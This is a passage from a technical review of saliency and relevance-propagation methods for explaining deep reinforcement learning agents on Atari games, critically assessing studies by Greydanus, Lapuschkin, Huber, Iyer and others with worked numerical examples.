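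The order of events supports the idea that the agent picks individual targets, but this evidence comes from watching videos. Greydanus and colleagues do not count how often the actor's saliency map highlighted an alien before the agent hit it.

Strong *Breakout* agents dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so the ball bounces above it and destroys many bricks. Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic map was nearly empty in one frame, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and the highlight stayed there for the next 70 frames. They describe this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. They had expected likely tunnel locations to be salient from early in the game. In their maps of the trained policy, the actor responded mainly to the ball and the paddle.

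The tunnel result therefore concerns the value estimate. A gap in the wall makes many points likely, so the critic should respond to it even if the policy never deliberately aimed at it. A saliency map from xaitk-saliency's developers also shows that holes in the wall strongly affect the value output. They suggest that the agent has learned to create these holes, but the map is weaker evidence for that than for the effect on value.

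Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the tunnelling explanation on a version of *Breakout* with an editable state. They trained an actor-critic agent with A2C, a close relative of A3C. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, they reasoned, a tunnel should stay salient when it moves. They mirrored the brick pattern, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle, and also shifted the bricks sideways in small steps. The highlight did not follow the tunnel. It faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, so it depended at least partly on location.

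This agent had no recurrent memory, so its result may not carry over to the agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained. A mirrored wall may also look unlike anything the agent saw in training. But that unfamiliarity would not make the general claim true, because an agent that can use a tunnel only where it usually digs one has not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

Such tests were rare at the time. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three of the claims had further experimental support. Eleven of the 46 claims relied on perturbation maps, and one of those had such support.

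### Maps during training and maps of weak agents

Greydanus and colleagues also compared agents saved every ten million training frames, using the same game frames for each. In *Breakout*, both maps were unfocused at first. With training, the actor map focused on the ball and paddle, and the critic map on the upper left corner, where the tunnel forms. In *Space Invaders*, half-trained agents fired without aiming, and the shield in front of the ship was salient. Later maps highlighted individual targets, including the valuable ship at the top of the screen. The maps changed least in *Pong*, shifting slightly towards the ball. The actor and critic generally responded to very different regions, which suggests that the shared shift in the logits does not dominate the actor maps.

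The researchers then used policy maps to find out why agents failed at three other games. In *Frostbite*, where the player jumps between ice floes, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the next floe. In *Enduro*, it highlighted distant mountains instead of a nearby car. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors Pac-Man had emptied of dots, but not to the ghosts or Pac-Man.

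The *Ms. Pac-Man* map was useful because it led the researchers to check the rewards. They found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it, so it had no immediate penalty to learn from. The explanations for *Frostbite* and *Enduro* are less certain. A floe or a car might be missing from the map because the LSTM had already stored its position.

### The hint-pixel test

For most game frames, nobody knows what the correct saliency map looks like. Greydanus and colleagues therefore trained agents whose source of information they could control. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, with one bright pixel marking the move that an expert agent selected. One group of agents learned to predict the expert's moves from these frames. A control group learned the same task with random hints, so those agents had to rely on the game.

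After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games (*Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*), with the agents given useful hints, which the paper calls overfit, depending on the hint pixels.

This is the paper's best evidence that the method works, but the test was easy. A few bright pixels in an otherwise plain area almost disappear under a blur. Blurring the hint in a single frame also removes information about the current move that the agent can only partly predict from memory. Neither condition holds for a large, slow object that the agent has been following for some time. The test shows that the maps can reveal a strong dependence, but it provides little evidence about whether an unhighlighted object is unimportant.

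Greydanus and colleagues then asked 31 students at Oregon State University to compare an overfit agent with a control agent in *Breakout*. The students watched videos without saliency maps, answered questions, and then watched the same videos with maps. The percentages for the question of which agent had the more robust strategy correspond to these numbers of students:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
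|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Overfit agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

The control agent gained seven votes. Many students said they switched because the overfit agent attended mainly to "the green dots". The share of students who said the overfit agent used the ball to make its decisions before they saw the maps was 67.7 per cent, and the same share named the hint pixels afterwards.

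All the students saw the maps second, so part of the improvement could come from watching the videos again. A group that watched twice without maps would have shown how much. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not choose the control agent, although the case was designed to have an obvious answer.

### Comparing agents with human gaze

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared blur maps with where expert players look. They trained agents on six Atari games with PPO (proximal policy optimization), another actor-critic algorithm, and computed the maps from the actor score with the same five-pixel spacing. The human data came from eye trackers, in sessions that gave players time to study each frame. Because agents get into situations that experts avoid, Guo and colleagues trained a separate network to predict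 human gaze for any frame. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze on test data.

The comparison used 100 frames per game from a trained agent's play and averaged the maps of five agents that differed only in their random seed. The maps' correlation with predicted human gaze was 0.170 for untrained networks and 0.320 for trained ones. Some of the resemblance to human attention therefore exists before any learning, because untrained networks already respond to visually striking features and blurring changes the picture most where it has contrast.

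Similarity to human gaze rose with the game score during training, with an average correlation of 0.813. A control map that showed only motion reached 0.404. Two quantities that both rise during training tend to correlate, so this does not show that human-like attention makes an agent play better.

The experiments with the discount factor γ are more informative because the researchers changed one cause and predicted its effect. A low γ makes an agent value mainly near-term rewards, and the maps changed in the direction this suggests. In *Breakout*, the map mainly highlighted the ball at γ = 0.9, both the ball and the number of remaining lives at 0.99, and the lives at 0.9999. In *Seaquest*, agents with γ above 0.9 also responded to the oxygen bar, which matters only later, and the agent with γ = 0.9 scored 15 per cent more than the one with 0.99.

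Guo and colleagues also used human gaze to sort an agent's mistakes, comparing frames from just before the agent lost a life with ordinary frames. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents' maps were less like human gaze before a lost life, which they interpret as a failure to perceive the enemy. In *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Seaquest*, the maps were more like human gaze. One *Ms. Pac-Man* map highlighted both Pac-Man and the ghost, yet the agent ran into the ghost, so they attribute the mistake to its policy. This is a reasonable way to find cases to study, but a frame just before a collision always contains a ghost next to Pac-Man, and that alone may cause the saliency and gaze maps to highlight the same area.

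Gaze is an imperfect standard because people can keep an object in mind without looking at it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, so they added a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which mainly penalises an agent for missing what humans look at.

They also extended the comparison to agents trained with other algorithms, including DQN. Similarity to gaze again went with higher scores, and the average correlation over five games was 0.631. However, computing the actor score from a DQN's Q-values makes the shared change δ̄ equal to the change in the average Q-value, so the map also reflects how good the state is.

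## Layer-wise relevance propagation on deep Q-networks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, divides a network's output among the input pixels, whereas gradients and blurring measure how the output would change if the input changed. Like computing a gradient, LRP takes a single backward pass through the network, but it passes back portions of the output rather than derivatives.

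### How LRP divides an output

The procedure starts at one output neuron, whose relevance is its own value f(x), while the other outputs get zero. Each neuron j then divides its relevance among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions. If q_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, then

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

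The fractions for each neuron j add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels p:

$$\sum_p R_p = \dots = \sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = f(x)$$

The formula does not define a contribution. The obvious choice is the product of neuron i's activation and the weight of its connection to j, because j's input is the sum of these products plus a bias. This works badly when positive and negative products nearly cancel. If the products are 3, 1 and −3, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 4 at j is split into 12, 4 and −12.

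The z-plus rule counts only the positive products and usually ignores the bias:

$$q_{ij} = \max(0,\; a_i w_{ij})$$

In this worked example of one layer, three lower neurons have activations of 2, 1 and 3. Upper neuron A has a relevance of 4 and weights of 1.5, 1 and −1. Upper neuron B has a relevance of 2 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 1.

| Lower neuron | Contribution to A | Relevance from A | Contribution to B | Relevance from B | Total relevance |
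|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Neuron 3 lowers A's input by 3 but gets no relevance from A. In a game, this can hide a danger. If a shark lowers the Q-value only through negative weights, the z-plus rule assigns it no relevance, even if removing the shark would raise the Q-value a lot.

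The first layer needs a different rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues scale pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a black pixel contributes zero whatever its weight, and much of a typical Atari screen is black. They use the w-squared rule there, which divides relevance by the squared weights alone:

$$q_{ij} = w_{ij}^2$$

Suppose a filter has weights of 2, 1 and −1 on three pixels with values of 0, 0.5 and 0. The z-plus rule gives all the relevance to the middle pixel. The w-squared rule gives two thirds to the first pixel, which is black, and a sixth to each of the others.

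The drawback is that this last step no longer depends on the picture. Each first-layer neuron spreads its relevance over its 8-by-8-pixel patch in a fixed pattern, wherever in the patch the object is. A tunnel in *Breakout* is made of black pixels and may be only one brick wide, or about four pixels in the shrunken frame, so some of the relevance on it could come from filters that respond to the edge of the next brick.

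### Relevance in *Breakout* during training

Lapuschkin and colleagues start from the Q-value of the action the DQN prefers. They add up the relevance scores across the four input frames, divide by the largest absolute score and enlarge the result to the size of the screen. This division discards the total, so the picture doesn't show whether the Q-value was 2 or 20.

Early in a game of *Breakout*, almost all the relevance is on the ball. The paddle briefly gets a lot when the ball is falling and near it. Once the agent has dug a tunnel through the brick wall, a cloud of relevance stays above the wall, even while the ball is below. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this clearly reveals the agent's strategy of keeping the ball up there.

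In the same study, the fully trained agent's Q-values for the different actions were almost equal except when a falling ball came near the paddle. In most frames, then, the map explains a number that hardly depends on the action. The cloud shows that the space above the wall raises the score the agent expects, but not that the agent aims for that space. The first finding agrees with the critic maps that Greydanus and colleagues obtained by blurring.

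To follow the maps through training, the researchers saved a DQN after each of 200 epochs of 100,000 updates. They recorded 2,000 frames from a game played by the fully trained network, took 500 from the early part and 500 from the late part, and gave the same frames to every saved network. They then compared each object's relevance with that of an average patch of the same size:

$$r = \frac{R_{\text{obj}} / n_{\text{obj}}}{R_{\text{all}} / n_{\text{all}}}$$

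Here R is the relevance that the object or the whole frame receives, and n is the number of pixels in it. A value of 1 means that the object receives relevance in proportion to its area. Dividing by the frame's total relevance prevents better agents from scoring higher only because their Q-values are larger. The regions for the ball and the paddle include two extra pixels on each side. The tunnel region consists of the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks.

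Across six training runs, relevance rose first on the ball, before the agents could play moderately well, and on the paddle a few epochs later. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off at around epoch 80. Because the frames were fixed, only changes in the weights can explain the rise. However, the researchers measured tunnels only at the sides, so a network that came to respond more strongly to the sides of the wall, with or without a tunnel, could produce the same curve. Measuring relevance on the outer columns before the agent cleared them, or on a gap in the middle, would have helped to show whether the network was responding to the tunnel or to its position.

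They also varied the depth of the network:

| Network | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Relevance during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 2 | Ball, then paddle, then tunnel |
| Older design | 2 | 2 | Ball and paddle about 5 epochs later, tunnel in two steps and finally higher |
| Small | 3 | 1 | Ball and paddle very early, tunnel never in focus |

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that a third convolutional layer speeds up object recognition, and that the small network lacks the capacity for the decisions that tunnelling requires. But the small network returned only three out of four balls, so it may instead have had too little experience of successful tunnelling.

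The size of the replay memory, which stores the past moves a DQN trains on, affected how relevance shifted to the tunnel. With five million stored moves, the shift came later and more abruptly than with 50,000, and relevance ended up more concentrated there. The researchers' explanation is that a large memory takes a long time to discard clumsy early games but also holds more examples of good late ones.

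When they repeated the main measurement with gradients, the tunnel did not show up, and the area around the ball got more saliency than the ball itself. They conclude that LRP gives clearer results, which is true, but clearer maps are not necessarily more faithful. The two methods measure different things, and they did not alter the tunnel in either measurement to see whether the Q-values or the agent's moves changed.

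LRP gave a more useful clue in *Video Pinball*. The maps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, and when the researchers inspected the games, they found that the agent scored by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. Anyone can confirm this from the agent's button presses. The maps also highlighted icons at the bottom of the screen that change each time the ball passes through a certain pipe. After the fourth pass, which earns an extra ball, the relevance moved to another pipe, and the agent began to steer the ball there.

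### The selective variant

The z-plus rule spreads relevance widely. In the standard Atari network, one neuron in the third convolutional layer can pass relevance to a region of 36 by 36 pixels. Huber, Schiller and André, in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), wanted maps that non-experts could read more easily, citing research that people prefer explanations that select a few causes over complete ones. In the convolutional layers, each neuron k passes all its relevance to the single input that contributed most:

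$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \begin{cases} R_k & \text{if } j = \arg\max_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example layer, A's 4 units would go to neuron 1 and B's 2 units to neuron 3, so neuron 2 would get nothing.

Saulières describes the method as selecting only the neuron with the highest activation in each convolutional layer. The formula instead selects one input for every neuron that has relevance, ranking inputs by activation times weight, so it can select more than one neuron per layer.

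Each of the 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 neurons in the third convolutional layer passes relevance to only one neuron in the second layer, which passes it to only one in the first. At most 3,136 of the 12,800 neurons in the first layer can therefore receive relevance, and usually far fewer do, because many neurons are inactive and many pass relevance to the same input. Each path ends in a patch of 8 by 8 pixels instead of 36 by 36.

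Huber and colleagues keep the z-plus rule for the fully connected layers and for the step from the first layer to the pixels, because selecting a single winner there too would leave only a few isolated pixels. The z-plus rule gives black pixels no relevance, so it cannot highlight the empty part of a *Breakout* tunnel, which the w-squared rule does highlight.

The relevance values in each map still add up to the explained output, but the selection makes the maps less stable. If two inputs contribute 51 and 49 per cent, the first receives all the relevance and the second receives none, and a slight change in the frame can reverse the result. An object that isn't highlighted may therefore have contributed almost as much as a highlighted one.

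The researchers tested the variant on dueling DQN agents, one for each of three Atari games of varying complexity. They had to decide how to start the relevance propagation because a dueling network computes its Q-value from two streams.

### Starting from a Q-value, V or an advantage

Huber and colleagues start from the Q-value and divide it between the streams. Writing Ã for the chosen action's advantage output minus the average over all actions, the Q-value is V̂ + Ã. They apply the z-plus idea to this sum:

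$$R_V = \frac{V^+}{V^+ + A^+}\,Q, \qquad R_A = \frac{A^+}{V^+ + A^+}\,Q$$

with V⁺ = max(0, V̂) and A⁺ = max(0, Ã). Some invented values show what this does:

| V̂ | Ã | Q | To the value stream | To the advantage stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1 | 15.1 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

In the first row, which uses the average state value that Wang and colleagues reported for *Seaquest*, over 99 per cent of the relevance goes to the value stream, so the map of the Q-value is almost entirely a map of the state value. In the last two rows the state value is negative, and the map comes entirely from the advantage stream. In *Pong*, the map could shift from almost all value stream to all advantage stream as the agent falls behind, although the agent's reasons for moving up or down stay the same.

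The last row also has the wrong sign. The advantage stream raised the Q-value by 0.1 but is assigned a relevance of −0.7. Huber and colleagues list the absence of negative scores among LRP's strengths, but that holds only if the starting value is positive. Under the z-plus rule every fraction is zero or positive, so the pixel scores have the same sign as the starting value.

The z-plus rule can also assign relevance to the wrong neuron in an ordinary DQN. If two hidden neurons contribute 2 and −5 to a Q-value of −3, the rule assigns the whole −3 to the first neuron, which raised the Q-value, and nothing to the second, which lowered it. This problem occurs in *Pong* but not in *Breakout*, because *Breakout* never takes points away.

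If one relevance map starts from V̂ and another from Ã, their totals add up to the Q-value whatever the signs, and the reader can see which stream a highlight came from. Huber and colleagues decided against separate maps for the two streams because the scores would not add up to the Q-value, but this objection applies to the raw advantage output, not to Ã. Under their own rule, when V̂ and Ã are both positive, the map of the Q-value is exactly the sum of these two maps, so showing them separately loses no information.

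The advantage output can contain an arbitrary amount common to all actions, and this amount still influences the map if LRP continues from there through the chosen action's weights alone. Because the final layer is linear, a researcher can correct for this by subtracting the average weights over all actions from the chosen action's weights. This gives a single unit that computes Ã up to a bias, and LRP can start from that unit. As with gradients, the same correction works on an ordinary DQN.

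### Curves of relevance over training

Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, quantified LRP maps for A2C agents, defining attention as relevance on labelled objects. They used three versions of *Pong* that look alike but have different rewards. The first is the normal game, and the second adds a ball that carries no reward. In the third, the agent gains a point for hitting the extra ball and loses one for missing it.

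The calculation runs LRP twice. The first pass goes from the network's output to its last hidden layer and selects the neurons that together hold 90 per cent of the relevance. The second pass gives each selected neuron in turn a relevance of 1 and traces it back to the pixels. One measure averages each object's relevance over the neurons, weighted by the neurons' relevance in the first pass. Another counts how often a neuron responds to a particular combination of objects, such as a ball together with the agent's paddle. The researchers used 150 frames in which all the objects were visible and none overlapped.

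Relevance on the agent's own paddle appeared late in training, at about the time the score rose. Across 50 trained agents per version, the ball that earned points in the normal way had the most relevance in the first two versions, and the extra ball had slightly more in the third. The worthless ball still had some relevance for agents trained with it.

Beylier and colleagues then tested the agents in 100 situations where both balls arrived at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. Agents mostly hit the ball with the higher relevance, and those trained with the worthless ball still sometimes went after it. In the third version the displayed scores had unusually high relevance, so the researchers repeated the test with every possible pair of scores on the screen. The scores influenced which ball the agents chose. One group of agents mostly hit the normal ball until their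 own displayed score approached 40, one point short of the end of the game, and then tended to switch. This is stronger evidence than the relevance curves, because the researchers changed the digits and observed a change in play.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar calculation to four algorithms, with ten agents each, on *Breakout*, *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. The algorithms are A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns rather than only their average. In *Breakout*, all the agents at first shifted relevance from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their play noticeably improved. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents shifted relevance back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60 per cent of it, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. Replay memory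 explains part of this difference, which fits Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding that replay memory affects relevance on the tunnel.

These percentages cannot be compared with Lapuschkin and colleagues' curves, because they sum the relevance of an object's pixels without correcting for its size, and the wall is much larger than the ball. Comparisons between algorithms are safer, because the frames were the same.

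However, the explained outputs were different. A DQN's outputs include the state value, which depends on the number of bricks left because that affects how many points can still be won. A policy's logits don't need to include this information. The high share for the bricks could therefore have reflected how the DQN estimates value, without having any bearing on how it plays.

A behavioural test makes this unlikely. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The DQN agents' moves evidently depended on how the bricks looked.

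In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar relevance profiles than agents trained with different algorithms. The separation between algorithms ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbations also showed the brick result and the differences between algorithms, so these findings are not specific to LRP.

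Unlike blur maps, the profiles cannot separate policy from value for actor-critic agents, because the actor and critic in *Attention Trajectories* share the hidden layer where the second pass starts. Both studies start the first pass by setting the initial relevance to the network's output, so adding the same constant to every logit could change which hidden neurons count as relevant, even though it doesn't affect the policy.

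### How much of the starting output reaches the pixels

The choice between propagating relevance from V and from an advantage matters only if it changes the saliency map. Sixt and colleagues argue in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that for many backward methods, including LRP with positive contributions only, it mostly does not.

For a given frame, the fractions for one layer form a matrix Z, in which column j describes how upper neuron j divides its relevance. The whole backward pass is then a chain of multiplications:

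$$R_{\text{pixels}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_L\, R_{\text{output}}$$

Under the z-plus rule, no entry is negative and each column adds up to one, so each multiplication takes weighted averages of columns. Averages of averages become more and more alike. Suppose that each of two neurons passes 60 per cent of its relevance to one neuron below and 40 per cent to the other, with the preference reversed for the second neuron:

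$$Z = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad Z^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.52 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.52\end{pmatrix},\quad Z^3 = \begin{pmatrix}0.504 & 0.496\\ 0.496 & 0.504\end{pmatrix}$$

After three layers, it hardly matters which neuron the relevance came from. In the limit, all the columns are equal and the product is a matrix of rank 1. Every starting point then gives the same map, and the later layers can only change its scale or reverse its sign. The argument does not apply to plain gradients, because matrices with negative entries can have differences between columns that averaging does not remove. Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence to rank 1 in a small network of six layers, one more than the standard Atari network has.

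In a dueling network, the value map and the advantage map pass through the same three convolutional layers. Let u_V and u_A be the relevance that the two streams deliver to the last of these layers, each scaled to a total of 1. Because the columns of the matrices add up to one and have no negative entries,

$$\lVert Z_1Z_2Z_3\,u_V - Z_1Z_2Z_3\,u_A\rVert_1 \;\le\; \lVert u_V - u_A\rVert_1$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The shared layers can shrink the difference between the two maps but never enlarge it. If the maps clearly differ, the streams must have used different neurons of the last convolutional layer. If the maps look alike, the streams may still have used different neurons, such as one filter that responds to a submarine and another that responds to a shark beside it.

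The locality of convolutions limits the damage. Neurons five or more cells apart in the last 7 by 7 grid have no pixels in common, so these layers cannot merge the left edge of the screen with the right. In the fully connected layers, however, each of a stream's 512 hidden units can draw on the entire grid, and averaging over many of them could leave both streams with little more than a picture of which neurons are active. The *Breakout* curves don't establish whether this happens in trained dueling agents, because relevance on the tunnel might have grown through changes in the convolutional filters, with little contribution from the layers that turn features into Q-values.

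The argument applies only partly to the selective variant. Its convolutional matrices have a single 1 in each column, so the relevance of two neurons stays completely separate unless they select the same input, in which case it merges permanently. The fully connected layers still use the z-plus rule. Sixt and colleagues did not test this variant.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested the variant in 2021 with a sanity check that replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, and redraws the saliency map. Saulières explains that the new maps should differ significantly from the original. If randomising the last layers leaves the map almost unchanged, the map cannot explain how those layers affect the choice between actions.

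A map could pass this check and still fail to distinguish value from advantage, since random weights may change it in ways unrelated to the choice of output. For a dueling agent, a more direct test would keep the weights fixed and change only the starting point of the propagation. The test would scale the maps for V̂ and Ã to the same total, measure the distance between them over many frames, and compare it with the distance between u_V and u_A. This would show how much of the distinction is lost in the shared layers.

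## Object-level saliency

Iyer and colleagues score whole objects by removing them from the frame one at a time. Gradients, blurring and LRP spread scores over the frame, so the reader has to decide which object a bright spot belongs to.

### Finding the objects

The method finds objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of an object across the frame and measures the similarity at every position. A companion paper from the same group gives the details. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the templates by hand and used the normalised correlation coefficient as the measure of similarity. In its standard form this is

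$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{x',y'} T'(x',y')\, I'(x+x',y+y')}{\sqrt{\sum_{x',y'} T'(x',y')^2 \,\sum_{x',y'} I'(x+x',y+y')^2}}$$

where T′ is the template minus its average brightness and I′ is the patch of the frame under it, also minus its average. R is 1 when the two patterns match exactly apart from brightness and contrast, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The program reports an object wherever R exceeds a threshold, which neither paper specifies.

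Li and colleagues checked the matcher on 100 random frames from each of five games. It never detected an object that was not there, but it missed 4 to 12 per cent of the real ones.

| Game | Object types | Objects found | Double DQN score | Score with object channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 2 | 96% | 29.3 | 29.6 |
| *River Raid* | 4 | 88% | 10,324 | 10,613 |
| *Space Invaders* | 3 | 94% | 2,567 | 2,585 |
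| *Bank Heist* | 3 | 96% | 987 | 978 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 6 | 92% | 2,029 | 2,453 |

The last column is for agents that receive the matcher's results as part of their input. The researchers added a channel to the picture for each type of object, with a 1 at every pixel of such an object and a 0 elsewhere. They gave these channels to DQN, Double DQN, dueling and A3C agents, trained each agent for 10 million frames, and averaged its scores over 50 games. Iyer and colleagues write that every agent with object channels beat its ordinary counterpart, but in the companion paper's scores this is true in 18 of 20 comparisons. Gaps as small as the one in *Freeway* mean little, because neither paper reports how much scores vary between training runs.

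Object saliency doesn't depend on the extra channels. The researchers also use it to draw maps for an ordinary Double DQN agent, which doesn't receive the matcher's output.

### Removing an object

For a frame s, let a be the action with the largest Q-value. The method covers object o with the background colour, which gives a new frame s_o, and computes

$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

The action stays the same in both terms, even if the agent would choose differently once the object is gone. If the Q-value of "right" is 10 and removing a dot lowers it to 8, the dot scores +2. If removing a ghost raises it to 13, the ghost scores −3. Iyer and colleagues call objects with positive scores "good" and objects with negative scores "bad".

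They say only that they remove the object by masking it "with background color". This is easy in *Space Invaders*, where most of the screen is black, but in *River Raid* the background can be blue water or green banks. The agents also receive four frames at once. If the mask covers a ghost only in the latest frame, the ghost remains in the other three, and the network may respond as if it had suddenly vanished. If the agent has object channels, the ghost's channel also still marks its position unless someone clears it or reruns the matcher on the masked frame. Anyone repeating the method has to settle these points, and different choices could give different scores.

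Iyer and colleagues say the method takes 2k runs of the network for k objects, but k + 1 are enough because Q(s,a) for the original frame only needs to be computed once. They expect k to be small, but a new maze in *Ms. Pac-Man* has well over a hundred dots. If each dot counts as an object, the number of runs is not far below the 257 that the blur method needs.

### The comparison with pixel maps

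Iyer and colleagues compare their object saliency maps with pixel saliency maps, which are unsmoothed gradients of Q(s,a) with respect to the input. They judge the two by eye on a *Ms. Pac-Man* frame in which a Double DQN agent moves right, and conclude that the object map is easier to understand.

The comparison changes two things at once, since one map takes derivatives with respect to pixels and the other removes whole objects. Part of the improvement may come from removing objects, and part from the tidy outlines, which any method produces when its scores are summed within each object. Summing the gradients over each object's pixels and drawing the totals in the same way would have separated the two effects.

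The shading is also ambiguous. Iyer and colleagues describe it once as the relative importance of the objects and elsewhere as their valence, meaning whether they help or harm. Saulières takes darker to mean more salient in the same *Ms. Pac-Man* map, and concludes that the agent focused on Pac-Man and the dots along the path to the right, but not on the spare-life icon, which is white. But if the shade follows the signed score, white could mean a strongly negative score instead of one near zero. Using a different colour for each sign would remove this ambiguity.

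### What changes when the unit is an object

An object map has sharp edges because every pixel of an object gets the same score. When a ball is about to hit a paddle, the blur method highlights them together, while object saliency scores them separately. However, an object map cannot show which part of an object matters, such as the end of the paddle that the ball is about to reach.

Object-level saliency gives a ball of a few pixels and a long paddle one score each, so size does not directly affect the score. By contrast, a method that adds up pixel saliency within each object favours large objects. The paddle still covers more of the screen than the ball, so a viewer may notice it first even when the two scores are equal.

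An object-level saliency map depends on what the researcher counts as an object. Suppose that removing any one of 100 dots lowers the Q-value by 0.05, and removing a ghost raises it by 1. The ghost dominates the map, although removing all the dots together may change the Q-value several times as much. If the researcher had treated all the dots as one object, they might have dominated. The same choice arises in *Breakout*, where the object could be a brick, a row of bricks or the whole wall.

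Removing one object at a time can also miss objects that have the same effect. Suppose two ghosts chase Pac-Man down a corridor, one close behind the other, and the Q-value is 2. Removing either ghost leaves the Q-value at 2, because the other still catches Pac-Man. Both ghosts therefore score zero, and the map suggests that the agent is ignoring the danger, even though removing both would raise the Q-value to 10. Removing objects in pairs would reveal this effect, but it would take about k²/2 more runs.

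An object-level saliency map leaves blank anything that has no template, such as the maze walls in the maps of Iyer and colleagues. A researcher who suspects that an agent depends on the score, as Zahavy and colleagues did, could add templates for the score digits. Empty space is harder to handle because there is no object to remove. The tunnel in *Breakout*, for example, is a gap where bricks are missing, though a researcher could paint the bricks back in and record the change.

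An object map leaves the background blank, though other methods may place much of their saliency there. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured how saliency divides between objects and background in custom versions of *Pong*, with 50 agents for each version. Gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring all placed more than 60 per cent of the saliency on the background. Some of this is noise or blur spilling over an object's edge, but the background also includes the space between the ball and the paddle. An object map therefore looks clean whether or not the agent uses the empty parts of the screen.

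### State value or choice of action

Because the chosen action's Q-value includes the state value, a positive score doesn't reveal whether the object makes the whole situation better or only the chosen move. An object can even decide the move and score zero. In this invented example, Pac-Man can go left or right, and the agent chooses left:

| Object removed | Q(left) | Q(right) | Object saliency | Agent's choice | Saliency minus average change |
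|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | – | left | – |
| Spare-life icon | 7 | 6 | +3 | left | 0 |
| Dot on the left | 8.5 | 9 | +1.5 | right | +0.75 |
| Ghost on the right | 10 | 12 | 0 | right | +1.5 |

The icon has the highest score but no effect on the choice. The ghost is why the agent avoids going right, but it scores zero because removing it changes only the Q-value of the rejected action.

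The last column applies the same correction as for gradients, which ranks the ghost first and reduces the icon's saliency to zero. Puri and colleagues raised a similar objection with examples from chess, where the objects are the pieces, and designed SARFA to address it.

### Two agents that disagree

Li and colleagues use object maps to explain why an ordinary Double DQN agent and one with object channels sometimes choose different moves. They sampled 1,000 states from a human's game of *Ms. Pac-Man*, and the two agents chose the same move in 98 per cent of them. In one of the remaining states, a ghost was just to the left of Pac-Man. The ordinary agent moved left, towards the ghost, and its map highlighted a dot beyond the ghost but not the ghost. The agent with object channels moved right, and its map highlighted the ghost.

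A nearby ghost should lower the Q-value of moving towards it, so a score near zero for the ghost in the first map suggests that the ghost had little effect on the agent's estimate. Comparing the two maps is less informative, because each explains the Q-value of the action its own agent chose, which is left in one map and right in the other. Drawing both maps for the same action would show whether the agents respond differently to the ghost.

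In another state, Pac-Man was in the upper right corner. The agent with object channels moved right, and its map highlighted dots near the right edge and at the left edge of the screen. Pac-Man can leave the maze on the right and reappear on the left, and Li and colleagues conclude that the network had learned this rule. But dots probably raise the Q-value wherever they are. If the agent had learned the rule, the dots on the left should matter more to Q(right) than to Q(down). Li and colleagues could have tested this with the same masked frames.

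### The human study

Iyer and colleagues tested their maps on 40 participants from the University of Pittsburgh, using a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent with object channels. In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip twice, saw three frames of object maps from around the last important move, and then judged whether the maps came from that clip. In half of the 20 trials, the maps came from another clip, in which Pac-Man was in the same area but moved differently.

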